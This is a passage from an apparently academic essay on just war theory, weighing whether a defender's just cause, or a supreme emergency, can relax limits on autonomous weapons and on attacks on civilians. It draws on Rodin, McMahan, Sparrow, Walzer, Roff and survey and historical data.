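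Rodin also sets out an argument for the permissive kind, based on proportionality. Capturing a bridge has moral value only for what it contributes to the war. So its capture might justify more civilian deaths when it helps repel an invasion than when it helps an unimportant cause, and none when it helps an unjust one. This is the strongest philosophical basis for a defender's exemption.

His objection is that people could not safely adopt such a rule. He imagines people choosing the rules of war without knowing which side they will be on, or whether they will be soldiers or civilians. They care about their own safety and about respecting others' rights, and they know two general facts:

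- At most half of the sides in wars can be just, because a war cannot be just on both sides but can be unjust on both. Assuming that just armies are not larger on average, most soldiers fight for an unjust side.
- Most soldiers on an unjust side believe that their cause is just. Few people will risk their lives without that belief, and wars often start because the parties disagree about who is in the right.

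Under a permissive rule, these people would probably one day use the extra permissions wrongly and kill civilians they had no right to endanger. When they really were defending themselves, an enemy who mistakenly claimed the same permissions would kill more civilians on their side. Rodin expects no military gain to offset these risks, because both sides would use the wider permissions and the war would only become more destructive. He compares the permissive rule to letting a defendant judge his own case.

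The claim that a defender would gain nothing by relaxing the limits is the weakest step in the argument for equal limits. An aggressor that already ignores a limit can't respond by dropping it, and a defender might have a weapon that its enemy lacks. But even if the defender gained, an army that wrongly believed it was defending itself would also relax the limits and kill civilians because of its mistake.

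Restrictive asymmetry does not carry these risks, because a soldier who wrongly believes his cause is just gains no new permission. One worry is that soldiers already guilty under the rule would have no reason to spare civilians. Rodin replies that killing a civilian is still worse than killing a soldier, just as a bank robber who kills an unarmed customer may face a heavier charge than one who kills an armed guard. He thinks soldiers could one day be tried for taking part in aggression by an impartial international court, but not by the winners. McMahan, too, would keep the law the same for both sides for the foreseeable future.

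### How Americans judge soldiers

An experiment suggests that Rodin was right to worry about what people do with a just cause. For *Just War and Unjust Soldiers* (2019), Sagan and Valentino surveyed 750 American adults in August 2014. Each person was randomly assigned one of five invented news reports about a war between the fictional countries Eastland and Westria, so about 150 people read each version. In every version, Eastland's soldiers attack a Westrian base and kill 500 troops. Eastland either started the war without provocation or is striking back after an invasion. In two versions, the soldiers then execute 48 unarmed civilians, mostly wives and children of Westrian troops.

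| Eastland's war and its soldiers' conduct | Soldiers acted ethically | Westria may imprison them |
|---|---|---|
| Aggression, no civilians killed | 22% | 56.9% |
| Self-defence, no civilians killed | 62.8% | 21.7% |
| Aggression, 48 civilians executed | 16.5% | 73.1% |
| Self-defence, 48 civilians executed | 34.4% | 50.6% |

Most respondents sided with the revisionists on the central question, judging the same attack far less ethical when it was part of an aggression. They gave less weight to excuses. In the fifth version, Eastland's aggressors were reluctant conscripts, and only 18.5 percent of respondents called their conduct ethical, not significantly different from the 22 percent for eager volunteers.

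In the massacre scenario, some respondents approved of conduct that no revisionist defends. The share who called the killers' conduct ethical was twice as high when the killers' side was defending itself as when it was the aggressor. Sagan and Valentino report in their notes that 43 percent wanted neither prison nor execution for the killers in the first case, compared with 18.5 percent in the second. They conclude that writing revisionist principles into the law of war would probably lead to more unethical conduct.

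That conclusion goes further than the data. The survey measured what distant observers excuse in an imaginary war, not how soldiers behave under different laws. The researchers predict that real loyalties would make people more lenient towards their own troops. In *The Condemnation-Absolution Syndrome* (2019), the political scientist Robert Keohane asked for a replication before anyone drew broad conclusions. Walzer suggested in *On Reciprocity and Practical Morality* (2019) that respondents might answer differently if the questions made them think about how they would want the other side to treat them.

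Still, the results fit Rodin's argument, because the respondents treated a just cause as a licence for murder without any legal encouragement. An Israeli experiment that Sagan and Valentino describe supports his claim about self-deception more directly. Benbaji, Amir Falk and Yuval Feldman asked Israelis to imagine commanding a unit in an army that had attacked its neighbour to seize gas deposits. More than half of them did not recognise that the other side's cause was just.

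### What follows for weapons

Whether a just cause can loosen a limit on a weapon depends partly on whom the limit protects. It cannot loosen a limit that protects civilians. A child near a Russian depot has the same right not to be killed whoever started the war, and McMahan counts her death against Ukraine. According to Braun, in *Ethics and the War against Ukraine*, Christian Enemark also separates the question of who started the war from the question of what soldiers may do when he examines Ukraine's drone strikes inside Russia.

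A limit that protects enemy soldiers is easier to challenge, because soldiers who are liable to attack may have no complaint about the kind of weapon that kills them. But liability covers only harm that helps to stop the threat. It does not cover inflicting needless suffering or killing a soldier who is trying to surrender. If Barry and Christie are right, some of these soldiers are not liable at all.

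Rodin accepts unequal rules that restrict aggressors but opposes those that give defenders extra permissions. A government could try to present a defender's exemption as the first kind, a restrictive asymmetry, because no treaty now requires human approval and a new one that bound only aggressors would give defenders nothing new. Compared with a treaty that binds everyone, however, it gives defenders an extra permission, and Rodin's reasons against such permissions apply. People choosing behind his veil of ignorance would expect most aggressors to believe that they were defending themselves and keep using the weapons. The one-sided treaty would therefore provide little more restraint than no treaty, so they would have reason to prefer a limit on both sides, provided that enough states kept it.

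## Which reasons for limiting autonomy weaken against an aggressor?

A state with a just cause can more easily justify loosening limits that protect enemy soldiers than limits that protect civilians. A treaty on autonomous weapons would also protect people in other countries, who will have to live with the weapons that the war makes normal. So a defender's just cause might defeat one reason for requiring human approval but not another.

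### Mistaken attacks on civilians

The most familiar reason is that software applies the rules of distinction and proportionality poorly where soldiers and civilians mix, so a person should check each target. The philosopher Robert Sparrow points out in *Robots and Respect* that a weapon that hunts armed men has to tell an assault rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella, while moving and in changing light. Even a correctly identified weapon may not indicate a military target, because in many places men carry weapons as a matter of honour, and children climb on old tanks in playgrounds. Proportionality is harder still to judge, because it depends on what destroying the target would achieve and whether it could be achieved another way.

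Sparrow thought in 2016 that such judgements might need human-level AI. Large models now handle context far better than anything available then, but a cheap drone that has lost its communications link can use only the software on board. Sparrow also accepted that autonomous weapons could be reliable where civilians are few or targets look distinctive, as in submarine warfare, air combat, or attacks on tanks inside a marked area.

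A just cause improves none of this. A Ukrainian drone is no better at recognising an umbrella because Ukraine was invaded.

A defender might answer that its drones need only make fewer mistakes than its soldiers. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines could meet this standard, because they feel no fear or anger and can take more risks to be sure of a target. Sparrow thinks the standard is too low. An army that negligently kills two civilians for every ten enemy soldiers cannot excuse itself by pointing out that other armies kill three. He also thinks it matters little that villagers might prefer robots to frightened troops, because an army that will endanger them either way has coerced their consent. This objection is weaker against a defender, since the invader forced the choice on both the army and the villagers. But the villagers would still have to prefer the drones,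 and they would have little reason to unless the drones were safer.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, build a permissive argument on this comparison. They borrow from engineering the idea of a tolerance level, the reliability a system must reach given its benefits, its costs and the people it endangers. If a flood expected once in 300 years destroys a bridge that met its required standard, people may die without anyone being to blame. They argue that the same could be true of some mistaken killings by autonomous weapons, if the weapons put enemy civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and at as little risk as the technology allows. They compare the weapons to a dam above a village, which may burst but benefits the villagers if it prevents more drownings than it threatens to cause.

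Simpson and Müller present these conditions as necessary, and leave open whether other objections might still rule the weapons out. They expected one of their examples, a system that patrols the border of eastern Ukraine and attacks only Russian armour and artillery, to meet the conditions.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a defender's unit launches 100 drones at enemy infantry near a village. If a human must approve strikes, jamming defeats most of the drones. Autonomous drones get through more often but also make more mistakes.

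| Average result of 100 launches | Human approval | Autonomous | What a just cause changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits on enemy soldiers | 20 | 70 | The moral value of the hits, but not their number |
| Hits on civilians | 0.2 | 2 | Nothing |
| Civilian hits per 100 hits on soldiers | 1 | about 2.9 | Nothing |

The autonomous drones hit three and a half times as many soldiers and ten times as many civilians. They hit 50 more soldiers and 1.8 more civilians, or 3.6 extra civilians for every 100 extra soldiers.

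On McMahan's account of liability, a just cause makes a large difference to the first row. The same autonomous drones would strike 72 people who were not liable to attack if the invader launched them, and 2 if the defender did. Simpson and Müller take no side on who is liable, but a reader can apply revisionist criteria like McMahan's within their scheme.

The two civilians are in the same position whoever launches the drones. A just cause could at most affect how much civilian harm the 70 hits can justify. Rodin set out that argument for giving defenders more leeway, but did not want it adopted as a rule because aggressors would use it too.

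The defender could instead hit 70 soldiers with human approval by launching 350 drones, which would hit 0.7 civilians on average. It should do that if it has enough drones, pilots and radio links. If it has only 100 drones, it must choose between hitting fewer soldiers and endangering more civilians. Whether it faces this choice depends on its supplies and on the jamming, and an invader may face the same shortage.

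The autonomous drones fail Simpson and Müller's first condition if the alternative is human approval. They might pass if the only other way to hit 70 soldiers were an artillery barrage that would hit five civilians. To match the 1% rate of the human-approved drones, they would have to hit no more than 0.7 civilians per 100 launches, perhaps by searching a smaller area or attacking only vehicles.

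### Who answers for a mistake

A mistake may also leave nobody to hold responsible. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. He asks whom a court should try, and argues as follows:

1. An army may wage war only if someone can justly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The designers cannot answer for this attack, because they built the weapon to learn and to act in ways they could not predict.
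3. The commander cannot, because she did not control the weapon's choice, just as she does not control a soldier who disobeys her.
4. The weapon cannot, because it makes no sense to punish a machine.
5. Nobody else is a plausible candidate, so an army may not use such a weapon.

Human Rights Watch (2015) describes a similar gap in criminal law. A commander is criminally responsible for a subordinate's crime only if she knew or should have known about it and failed to prevent or punish it. Prosecutors could rarely prove this for a machine's act. Programmers and manufacturers would usually avoid liability too, because they might not have foreseen what the weapon would do.

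Simpson and Müller reply to Sparrow with the example of child soldiers in the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa. The children may be too young to bear full responsibility for their killings, but this does not excuse Joseph Kony, the group's leader, or the adults who armed them. Someone who entrusts a weapon to an incompetent user is responsible for what follows. Likewise, engineers would be responsible for building an autonomous weapon to the required standard, governments for setting that standard, and commanders for using the weapon only in the conditions it was built for. This is convincing for today's drones, which match what their sensors detect to a list of targets. Sparrow conceded in *Robots and Respect* that some weapons then in development probably had no agency and merely carried out their users' intentions. The reply does less to close the gap in criminal law, because a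 court needs more than moral responsibility to convict.

A just cause does not help with either responsibility gap. Even if nobody need answer for the death of an invader who was liable to attack, the soldiers in Sparrow's example were trying to surrender, and a mistake may equally kill civilians. A defender also has its own reason to keep responsibility traceable, since it will probably want to prosecute the invader's commanders, who could blame their machines too.

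### Respect for the person killed

Many people would object to a machine choosing whom to kill even if it made no mistakes. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow explains this objection by starting from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that hostility, even in war, must be directed at its target as a person. Sparrow suggests that when software selects the target, nobody decides whether that particular person should live or die, and this seems deeply disrespectful.

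Sparrow sees a problem with this. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates does not know whom it will kill, and a landmine kills whoever sets it off. If an autonomous drone is only a tool, the officer who launches it may stand in the same relation to its victims. So he relies on convention instead. Mutilating a dead enemy is a war crime, even though it causes him no suffering, because it expresses contempt, and what counts as contempt depends partly on what people think. Since a survey found strong public hostility to robots licensed to kill, Sparrow concludes that using them disrespects their targets, and that this is enough to justify a ban.

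Simpson and Müller expect public hostility to autonomous weapons to fade as people get used to robots, as it did with supermarket self-checkouts. They add that only people nostalgic for chivalry now find artillery disrespectful. Their prediction may be wrong, but a ban that rests on public opinion could weaken if that opinion changes.

Sparrow compares killing by autonomous weapons to mutilating corpses, and the comparison shows why a just cause does not weaken his argument. Ukrainian soldiers may not mutilate dead Russians, however unjust the invasion, because a soldier who has lost his right not to be attacked keeps some claim to decent treatment. So if death by machine is degrading, it degrades the aggressor's soldiers too. A defender can deny that it is degrading, but the same denial then applies to killing by the invader's machines.

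### The martial contract

One objection depends directly on the moral equality of combatants. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins argue in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that an autonomous weapon can wrong an enemy soldier even if it kills him quickly and by the rules. They think a soldier ordinarily does not wrong an enemy by killing him, because soldiers are party to a tacit martial contract. By enlisting, each soldier gives up his claim against attack by enemy soldiers who follow the rules of war, and gains permission to attack them.

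On this view, we can give up rights only to someone who can bear duties, which requires understanding why human life matters. A machine does not fear death or value its own life, so it cannot appreciate what it takes from its victim and cannot receive permission to kill. An officer also cannot pass her own permission on to it. A client who lets an accountant see her financial papers has not allowed him to send them to another firm, and a business executive cannot hand a negotiation to his seven-year-old daughter. An officer who launches an autonomous weapon therefore breaks the contract, and the soldiers it attacks can reasonably resent her for it.

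Using guns and missiles does not break the contract, because a person chooses the targets. Skerker and colleagues also grant that a simple autonomous weapon may be only the means by which a soldier kills. Their objection applies to sophisticated future weapons that can follow the rules of war at least as well as people. It may not apply to a drone that recognises tanks, and it does not apply to a weapon that homes in on a target a pilot has marked.

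Revisionists reject the contract, so on their view a just cause could defeat the objection as it applies to enemy soldiers. If a Russian soldier is liable because he threatens people unjustly, it is hard to see why he is liable to attack by a Ukrainian rifleman but not by a Ukrainian drone. A Russian attack wrongs Ukrainian soldiers whether a drone or a rifleman carries it out.

Skerker and colleagues reply that a contract giving permissions only to the just side would be unworkable, because no international body can definitively determine which side that is and enforce its answer. This is a good reason for soldiers to follow equal rules, but a weaker reason to believe that both sides have equal rights, since one of them may be in the wrong even when no court can say so. Skerker and colleagues do not try to refute the revisionists, and mainly aim to explain why many people find these weapons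 grotesque.

The model has other limits that matter in Ukraine. It covers volunteers but not conscripts, for whom the argument is harder to make. It also assumes that soldiers serve "basically just" states, which largely respect their inhabitants' basic rights and enforce the law fairly. A Ukrainian official could argue that Russia does not fit this description.

The second part of the contract concerns civilians. Skerker and colleagues think that civilians accept some risk from foreign armies in return for protection by their own, but only if the people imposing that risk weigh civilian lives with proper reluctance. Revisionism doesn't exempt a defender from that condition.

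### Soldiers who have stopped fighting

Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects soldiers who are *hors de combat*, or out of combat. This includes anyone who is in the enemy's power, clearly wants to surrender, or is too badly wounded to defend himself, as long as he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. The protection also covers soldiers whom their enemy should have recognised as out of combat, so an army cannot escape the rule by using a sensor that misses the signs.

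Signs that a soldier is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight are hard for a machine to detect. Sparrow points out that a gravely wounded soldier lying alone may look the same to a machine as one waiting in ambush. Armies could agree on an electronic beacon to signal surrender, but an unconscious soldier may not be able to switch it on. Limiting the weapon to a marked area reduces the danger to civilians but not to wounded soldiers, who are most likely to be lying where the fighting is.

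Umbrello and Wood argue in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status* that the protection for soldiers who are hors de combat should cover more soldiers as weapons improve. They imagine tanks in an empty desert that meet a platoon with only rifles and no radio. Because the platoon cannot hurt the tanks or call for help, Umbrello and Wood think its soldiers are already in the enemy's power, even though they are healthy and armed. If infantry were walking beside the tanks, the platoon could kill some of the infantry and would no longer be hors de combat. By the same reasoning, soldiers who are powerless against an autonomous weapon, and can harm nobody else, should be protected from it.

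Umbrello and Wood's reading is broader than the usual one. Armies routinely bomb soldiers who cannot shoot back, and Umbrello and Wood admit they have no direct answer to the example of a supply train far behind the front. Even under their reading, most Russian infantry advancing on a Ukrainian trench would still be targets, because they can kill the people in it.

Autonomous weapons may attack soldiers who have surrendered or otherwise stopped being a threat. This reason for limiting them doesn't weaken against an aggressor, because even revisionist just war theorists hold that a soldier's liability to attack ends when he stops being a threat. It counts heavily against free-hunting drones that look for people on foot, and less against drones that look for moving armoured vehicles, though their crews can surrender too.

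### Roff's case against a robot defence

Each of these arguments concerns people whom the weapons might kill. Roff (2015), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Jus Ad Bellum Proportionality*, considers a war's wider effects. She argues that even the clearest case of defence against an unjust aggressor would be disproportionate if the defender fought with autonomous weapons. Proportionality here is a moral test for going to war, which compares the whole war with what would have happened without it. Following the philosopher Thomas Hurka, she counts every foreseeable harm, including harm to other countries, but only the benefits that belong to the just cause, such as saving the state's independence.

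In Roff's first scenario, State A unjustly threatens the territory or sovereignty of State D, which can capitulate or send autonomous weapons with no human troops. Fighting looks easy to justify, because D loses nobody and the harm falls mostly on the aggressor. Roff's first doubt is that A's forces would meet only machines, so the immediate threat would be to property, and the law does not generally allow killing in defence of property. A defending state can answer that the real threat is to its rights, whatever weapons it uses.

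Her second doubt is that the scenario stops after one round. If D's rights are worth fighting for, they must be worth fighting for when the machines fail. In the second scenario, D therefore faces another choice at a later time, between sending human soldiers with conventional weapons and capitulating. It must add up the benefits (b) and harms (h) of every round:

P = [b(T1) − h(T1)] + [b(T2) − h(T2)] + …

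The war is proportionate only if P is at least zero. The terms for later rounds depend on how D fights in the first round, because the enemy reacts to it. Roff thinks that starting with autonomous weapons adds two large harms to the later rounds.

- **Peace becomes harder to reach.** Sending machines tells the enemy that its soldiers are not worth a human opponent. Roff cites evidence that American drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia bred hatred and helped armed groups to recruit. Wars between parties who hate each other last longer and tend to end in total defeat or surrender. This makes it harder for D to achieve its own aims.
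- **Other states arm themselves.** If one country uses these weapons, others will feel they need them, and war will become easier to start.

She concludes that a threatened state must be willing to risk its people's lives first and do without autonomous killing. She acknowledges that this sounds perverse, but argues that considering only one round leaves out the lives that would be lost later, including those of the defender's own people. She also calls her arguments conjectural.

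Phillips (2021), in *The Automation of Authority*, gives the fullest reply to Roff. On property, he counts territorial integrity as the good at stake, as a defender would. On hatred, he argues that any imbalance of numbers, position or technology causes resentment, and that justice does not require a defender to appease an enemy who is in the wrong. On the arms race, he notes that states must still exhaust peaceful means before they fight, and he expects oversight to prevent abuse because he takes the states able to build such weapons to be stable democracies. That last claim was doubtful even when he made it. Roff's article had already opened with a 2014 quotation from Dmitry Rogozin, then Russia's deputy prime minister, who wanted robots to fight "so that our boys do not die".

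Blanchard and Taddeo (2022), in *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum*, add that nobody can calculate the long-term harms, because each war changes the length and severity of the next and there is no rule for predicting how. They stress that this does not make the weapons acceptable. The uncertainty also weakens the defender's case, since a defender cannot show that the long-term harms are small.

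Roff's argument about hatred applies poorly to Ukraine. She assumes a defence by machines alone, which she admits was unlikely in the near term, but Ukrainian soldiers have risked their lives since the first day of the invasion. The hostility between Russia and Ukraine has much larger causes than whether a pilot confirmed a strike. Her evidence on peace-making also comes mainly from civil wars, and she notes that 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended in negotiated settlements.

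Roff's argument about the spread of weapons is more serious, because the harm falls on people who have no part in the war. A just cause does not reduce that harm, but it gives the defender benefits to weigh against it, and these may be very large. The aggressor has no just cause, so in Hurka's terms the benefits of its war are zero and any harm makes it disproportionate. Roff estimates neither the harms nor the benefits, so she does not show that the harms of spread would outweigh saving a country from conquest. She does show that a defender has to count them.

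Phillips worries more about another condition for a just war, that only a legitimate authority may start one. An autonomous weapon guarding a border in peacetime might open fire when no government has decided to fight. This reason for limits no longer applies against a state that has already invaded, though a drone that strayed into a neutral country could still start a new conflict.

### The duty to spare one's own soldiers

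The philosopher Bradley Strawser is a well-known defender of the objection Roff anticipated. In 2010 he proposed the principle of unnecessary risk, which says that a state must not expose its soldiers to deadly danger it could avoid. He used it to argue that an army must replace crewed aircraft with remotely piloted ones if it can do so without a significant loss of capability. The duty applies only to just actions. An invader can hardly appeal to it, because it could protect its soldiers by withdrawing them.

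Strawser refused to extend the principle to autonomous weapons because he thought the objections to them outweighed it. Erich Riesen does extend it to them in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2022 essay on the Blog of the APA. He also counts psychological harm, such as post-traumatic stress, and what he calls moral risk, the danger of becoming guilty of a wrongful killing. He imagines a drone strike that would kill three civilians along with the terrorists it targets. He argues that a panel of eleven people should decide whether to strike, even if a lone commander would judge equally well, because guilt does less damage when many people share it. He thinks autonomous weapons would spread guilt in a similar way among designers, testers, regulators and officers.

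Riesen counts it as a benefit that guilt for a killing is shared among many people, but this is close to what Human Rights Watch fears. It doesn't help a family that wants to know who killed their son if eleven people each feel a little guilty. Riesen's stronger point is that nobody dies if the enemy destroys a machine, so its designers can require more certainty before it fires than a frightened soldier would.

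This principle matters to Ukraine, because its drone pilots work within reach of Russian weapons and the infantry beside them may die if the drones do not arrive. But the principle does not override the protection of civilians. Riesen defends only weapons that comply with the laws of war at least as well as the average system under human control. The autonomous drones in the invented example cause almost three times the civilian harm per military hit, so they would probably fail this condition. Simpson and Müller likewise reject tactics that make soldiers safer by putting enemy civilians in more danger. If the autonomous drones were as accurate as the approved ones, the duty to spare soldiers would give a just defender, but not its attacker, a strong reason to use them.

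The table sets out the reasons for limits, followed by this one reason against them.

| Reason | Whom it protects | Effect of a just cause |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken attacks on civilians | Civilians near the target | Does not reduce the harm, though it gives the military gain moral value |
| Nobody answers for mistakes | Victims of wrongful attacks | None |
| Disrespect for the person killed | Enemy soldiers | None, if death by machine is degrading at all |
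| Martial contract, for soldiers | Enemy soldiers | Defeats the reason if revisionists are right |
| Martial contract, for civilians | Civilians near the target | None |
| Failure to recognise surrender or wounds | Soldiers out of combat | None |
| Hatred that prolongs the war | People on both sides | The benefits of defence may outweigh it |
| Arms races and spread | People in other countries, now and later | Does not reduce the harm, but the benefits of defence may outweigh it |
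| War started by a machine | Everyone a new war would endanger | Removes the reason against the invader, but not towards neutral states |
| Duty to spare one's own soldiers (against limits) | The defender's soldiers | Gives the defender a reason that the aggressor lacks |

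## Does a threat to national survival suspend the limits?

Most of the reasons for protecting civilians from autonomous weapons apply no matter who launches them. A defender close to defeat can accept this and still argue that the reasons must give way, because the nation would not survive if it kept the limits. Walzer made the best-known version of this argument in the same book in which he defended the moral equality of combatants. He took the term "supreme emergency" from Winston Churchill and required that the danger be both imminent and "of an unusual and horrifying kind". The imminent loss of a border province is not grave enough to qualify, and what a murderous neighbour may do in ten years is not imminent enough. Walzer argues that leaders may override the rights of innocent people if the danger meets both conditions and no other way of fighting offers a reasonable chance of success.

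Walzer distinguishes this from having one's back to the wall. Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, wrote in 1932 that a man about to be killed will use any weapon he has, whatever he has promised. Walzer replies that people can accept death rather than kill an innocent person, and that we often think they must. Leaders are in a harder position because they would be sacrificing other people. But what they may do depends on what defeat would bring, which could range from an indemnity to mass murder. Hoskins's remark that a state under existential threat will use whatever means possible has the same gap as Baldwin's, since it predicts what a state will do without showing that the state may do it.

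### The bombing of German cities

Walzer's main example is Britain after the fall of France in 1940, when bombers were its only means of attacking Germany. The crews could operate effectively only at night, and a 1941 study found that only a third of the planes that attacked their target dropped their bombs within five miles of it. Because bombing was so inaccurate, Bomber Command had aimed at city centres since late 1940, and in 1942 it made working-class housing its main target. The raids killed some 300,000 Germans over the whole war, most of them civilians.

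Walzer describes the decision to bomb German cities as a wager of a definite crime against an immeasurable evil. He thinks the danger justified that wager from the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942, when Hitler's armies were winning everywhere. In July 1942 Churchill acknowledged that the Soviet and American war efforts had opened other ways to win, yet the raids grew heavier. Walzer concludes that most of the German civilians killed in the raids died without moral justification.

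Walzer argues that leaders who bomb civilians in a real emergency are still guilty. The victims have lost none of their rights, so the bombing is a crime even though the leaders ought to do it. He thinks Britain went a little way towards admitting this after the Second World War, when it denied Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, the honours it gave other commanders.

Churchill used the phrase "supreme emergency" months before Walzer thinks Britain faced one. He was arguing for mining the waters of neutral Norway, through which Germany shipped Swedish iron ore. Britain had not yet fought a major battle and was hoping for a quick victory, so Walzer calls the plan mere expediency. The British laid the mines on 8 April 1940, and Germany invaded Norway the next day. Churchill declared the emergency too early even against an enemy as dangerous as any in modern history.

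### Why a just cause does not loosen the rules by degrees

A defender might prefer a rule that doesn't require an emergency. The philosopher John Rawls wrote that the limits on a country's methods are more severe when its right to fight is doubtful. Walzer considers a broader version, which he calls the sliding scale: "the more justice, the more right". On this scale, Ukraine could relax some limits throughout the war simply because Russia invaded it.

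Walzer objects that the rules protecting civilians draw a line that leaves no room for partial rights. If lawmakers made room for them, only usefulness and proportionality would restrain soldiers within it, and soldiers who wrongly believed their cause was just would use it too. Rodin reached a similar conclusion about permissions for the just side. Walzer's example is President Truman's defence of the atomic bombing of Hiroshima. Truman said that the United States had used the bomb against those who attacked Pearl Harbor and starved and executed prisoners of war, as if the people of Hiroshima had lost their rights because of what their government and army did. Walzer's maxim is to "do justice unless the heavens are (really) about to fall".

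Rawls also came to accept an emergency exception. In *50 Years After Hiroshima*, he called the fire-bombing of Japanese cities and the atomic bombing "very great wrongs" and allowed attacks on civilians only in "times of extreme crisis". In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he agreed that Britain had faced such a crisis, but he described the stakes as civilised life everywhere and the future of constitutional democracy, rather than Britain's own survival. Medina (2024), in *The Incompatibility of Rawls's Justice as Fairness and His Just War Approach*, interprets Walzer as letting any political community invoke the exception, whatever its moral qualities, and Rawls as reserving it for the protection of "well-ordered" peoples, which respect human rights and do not attack others. On that reading, a democracy such as Ukraine could qualify, but it might not if the danger has to reach beyond a single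 country, as Rawls's description of Britain suggests.

Medina objects that Rawls bases his theory of justice on Kant's principle that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. Killing civilians to frighten their government, which Medina calls "emergency terrorism", violates that principle. The objection applies less to Walzer, because he admits that the act violates rights.

### Who may claim the exception

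Ordinary self-defence cannot justify the exception, because it permits force only against an attacker. Orend (2005), in *Is There a Supreme Emergency Exemption?*, illustrates this with a man who escapes a murderer by using a bystander as a shield. We may forgive him, but he had no right to do it. Walzer accepts that individuals may not attack innocent people to save themselves, and has trouble explaining why nations may. If the justification were only that the bombing saves more lives than it takes, large nations would have more rights than small ones, and he doubts that they do. He answers that political communities pass a way of life from one generation to the next, and that a world where whole peoples are massacred or enslaved is unbearable in a way that a world with individual murders is not.

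The Australian philosopher C.A.J. Coady, whose argument Primoratz (2011) sets out in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, replies that this argument does not explain why only states have the privilege. Insurgent groups can also speak for a community, and a large corporation or a single desperate person could make a similar plea. The exception is believable only because it is rare, and it would not be rare if all of them could invoke it, so Coady would give it to nobody. Toner (2005), in *Just War and the Supreme Emergency Exemption*, argues that if a community may kill innocents to save itself, so may a person. He regards this as a serious cost of the doctrine, though not a refutation of every argument for it.

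Primoratz accepts half of Coady's objection. He thinks a stateless people has as good a claim as a state but an individual does not, partly because one murder differs in scale from the destruction of a people. Walzer later conceded that a non-state group facing genocide might have a claim, but denied that any recent terrorist campaign had met that test. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, defends Walzer's doctrine as tightly limited and consistent with his view of the value of political community. Still, if the exception exists to protect peoples, a militia defending its villages from extermination could claim it just as a state could, and any rule on autonomous weapons based on it would have to cover such groups.

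Orend instead thinks a supreme emergency is a moral tragedy in which every option is wrong. A nation that kills civilians to survive therefore has no justification, but it may have an excuse, like the terrified man with his human shield. Primoratz answers that governments do not decide in a state of terror. British ministers and officers discussed the bombing in committees, compared alternatives and wrote memoranda. His reply applies even more strongly to autonomous weapons, because a ministry that spends several months writing software requirements and signing contracts cannot plead that it acted out of terror.

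### A government, a state or a people

Politicians call a war "existential" when it threatens their government, their country's independence or their people's lives, and these are very different losses.

| What defeat would destroy | Example | Grave enough for a supreme emergency? |
|---|---|---|
| The government | Iraq in 2003 | No |
| The state's independence | Kuwait in 1990 | Disputed |
| A people's life in its homeland | Bosnian Muslims in 1992 | Yes for Primoratz |
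| A people's physical existence | Rwandan Tutsi in 1994 | Yes, though Walzer hesitates over a threat to one people alone |
| Several peoples | Europe under the Nazis | Yes |

Walzer leaves it unclear whether losing independence is enough to suspend the limits. He calls the survival and freedom of political communities the highest values of international society, but he also says that the danger must be of the same kind as Nazism. Primoratz argues that losing independence, however deplorable, cannot justify killing and maiming civilians on a large scale, because an oppressed nation, unlike an exterminated one, can hope to become free again. He therefore limits the exception to two "moral disasters", the extermination of a people and its violent removal from its land. He thinks the British bombing failed this stricter test.

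Walzer's argument applies only when a people is threatened. It rests on the wrong of destroying a community that connects the dead, the living and the unborn, and such a community can outlast both its government and a period of foreign rule. The Poles remained a people through more than a century without independence. But an occupier may set out to destroy the language, schools and families of those it rules, in which case losing independence is the first step towards ceasing to be a people.

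Even this test is less exact than it looks. Orend asks whether a "widespread" massacre means 5, 10 or 50 percent of the population, and what proof of the enemy's intentions leaders must have. The American philosopher Stephen Nathanson, whose view Primoratz discusses, expects people to call any frightening situation a supreme emergency, and cites the American reaction to the attacks of 11 September 2001. He would make the protection of civilians absolute. Primoratz replies that people can misapply any moral rule. *The supreme emergency of war*, a 2014 article on Walzer, argues instead that if supreme emergencies exist, every situation that justifies war is and ought to be one. On that view, a defender with a just cause could always use the exception, so the test would not restrain anyone fighting justly.

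The attacker may also claim that its survival is threatened. Russian leaders, for example, speak of their country's survival. In *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, Waldron asks whether an exemption for such threats must apply neutrally, so that both sides could use it.

### How states behave when they are losing

Nathanson's worry is partly factual, and the political scientist Alexander Downes has studied the closest historical evidence. In *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (2006), he asked why states attack civilians despite the moral and legal rules against it. He compared 100 interstate wars between 1816 and 2003 statistically, testing several possible causes together. According to Duck of Minerva's *Tallying Collateral Damage* (2009), his data include low, medium and high estimates of civilian deaths for each party, and a separate yes-or-no judgement on whether its government targeted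 civilians directly.

Two causes stood out:

- **Desperation.** In long and costly wars of attrition, governments become anxious to win and to reduce their own losses. Attacking civilians lets them continue the war more cheaply and may force the enemy to give up.
- **Conquest.** An army that means to annex territory attacks the people who live there, because they might resist it now or rebel later.

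Downes tested the plausibility of the first explanation with a case study of the British blockade that starved Germany in the First World War. His *Restraint or Propellant?* (2007) found that democracies killed more civilians in wars of attrition than in other wars, and that in those wars of attrition they killed about as many as autocracies did, or perhaps more. In *Targeting Civilians in War*, Downes attributes the relative restraint of the American-led campaigns against Iraq in 1991 and 2003 to their speed, since a government that quickly defeats a weak enemy does not face the temptation to target civilians.

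The data have weaknesses. *Victims of War*, a review of Downes's book in the Wilson Quarterly, notes that nobody knows the civilian toll of the First World War even to the nearest million, and that Downes treats "civilian" and "noncombatant" as the same thing. A link between attrition and attacks on civilians also does not show what leaders believed when they ordered the attacks. But other evidence suggests that the law does little to stop such attacks. *Covenants Without the Sword* (Valentino, Huth and Croco 2006) examined all interstate wars from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that states that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions killed fewer civilians intentionally.

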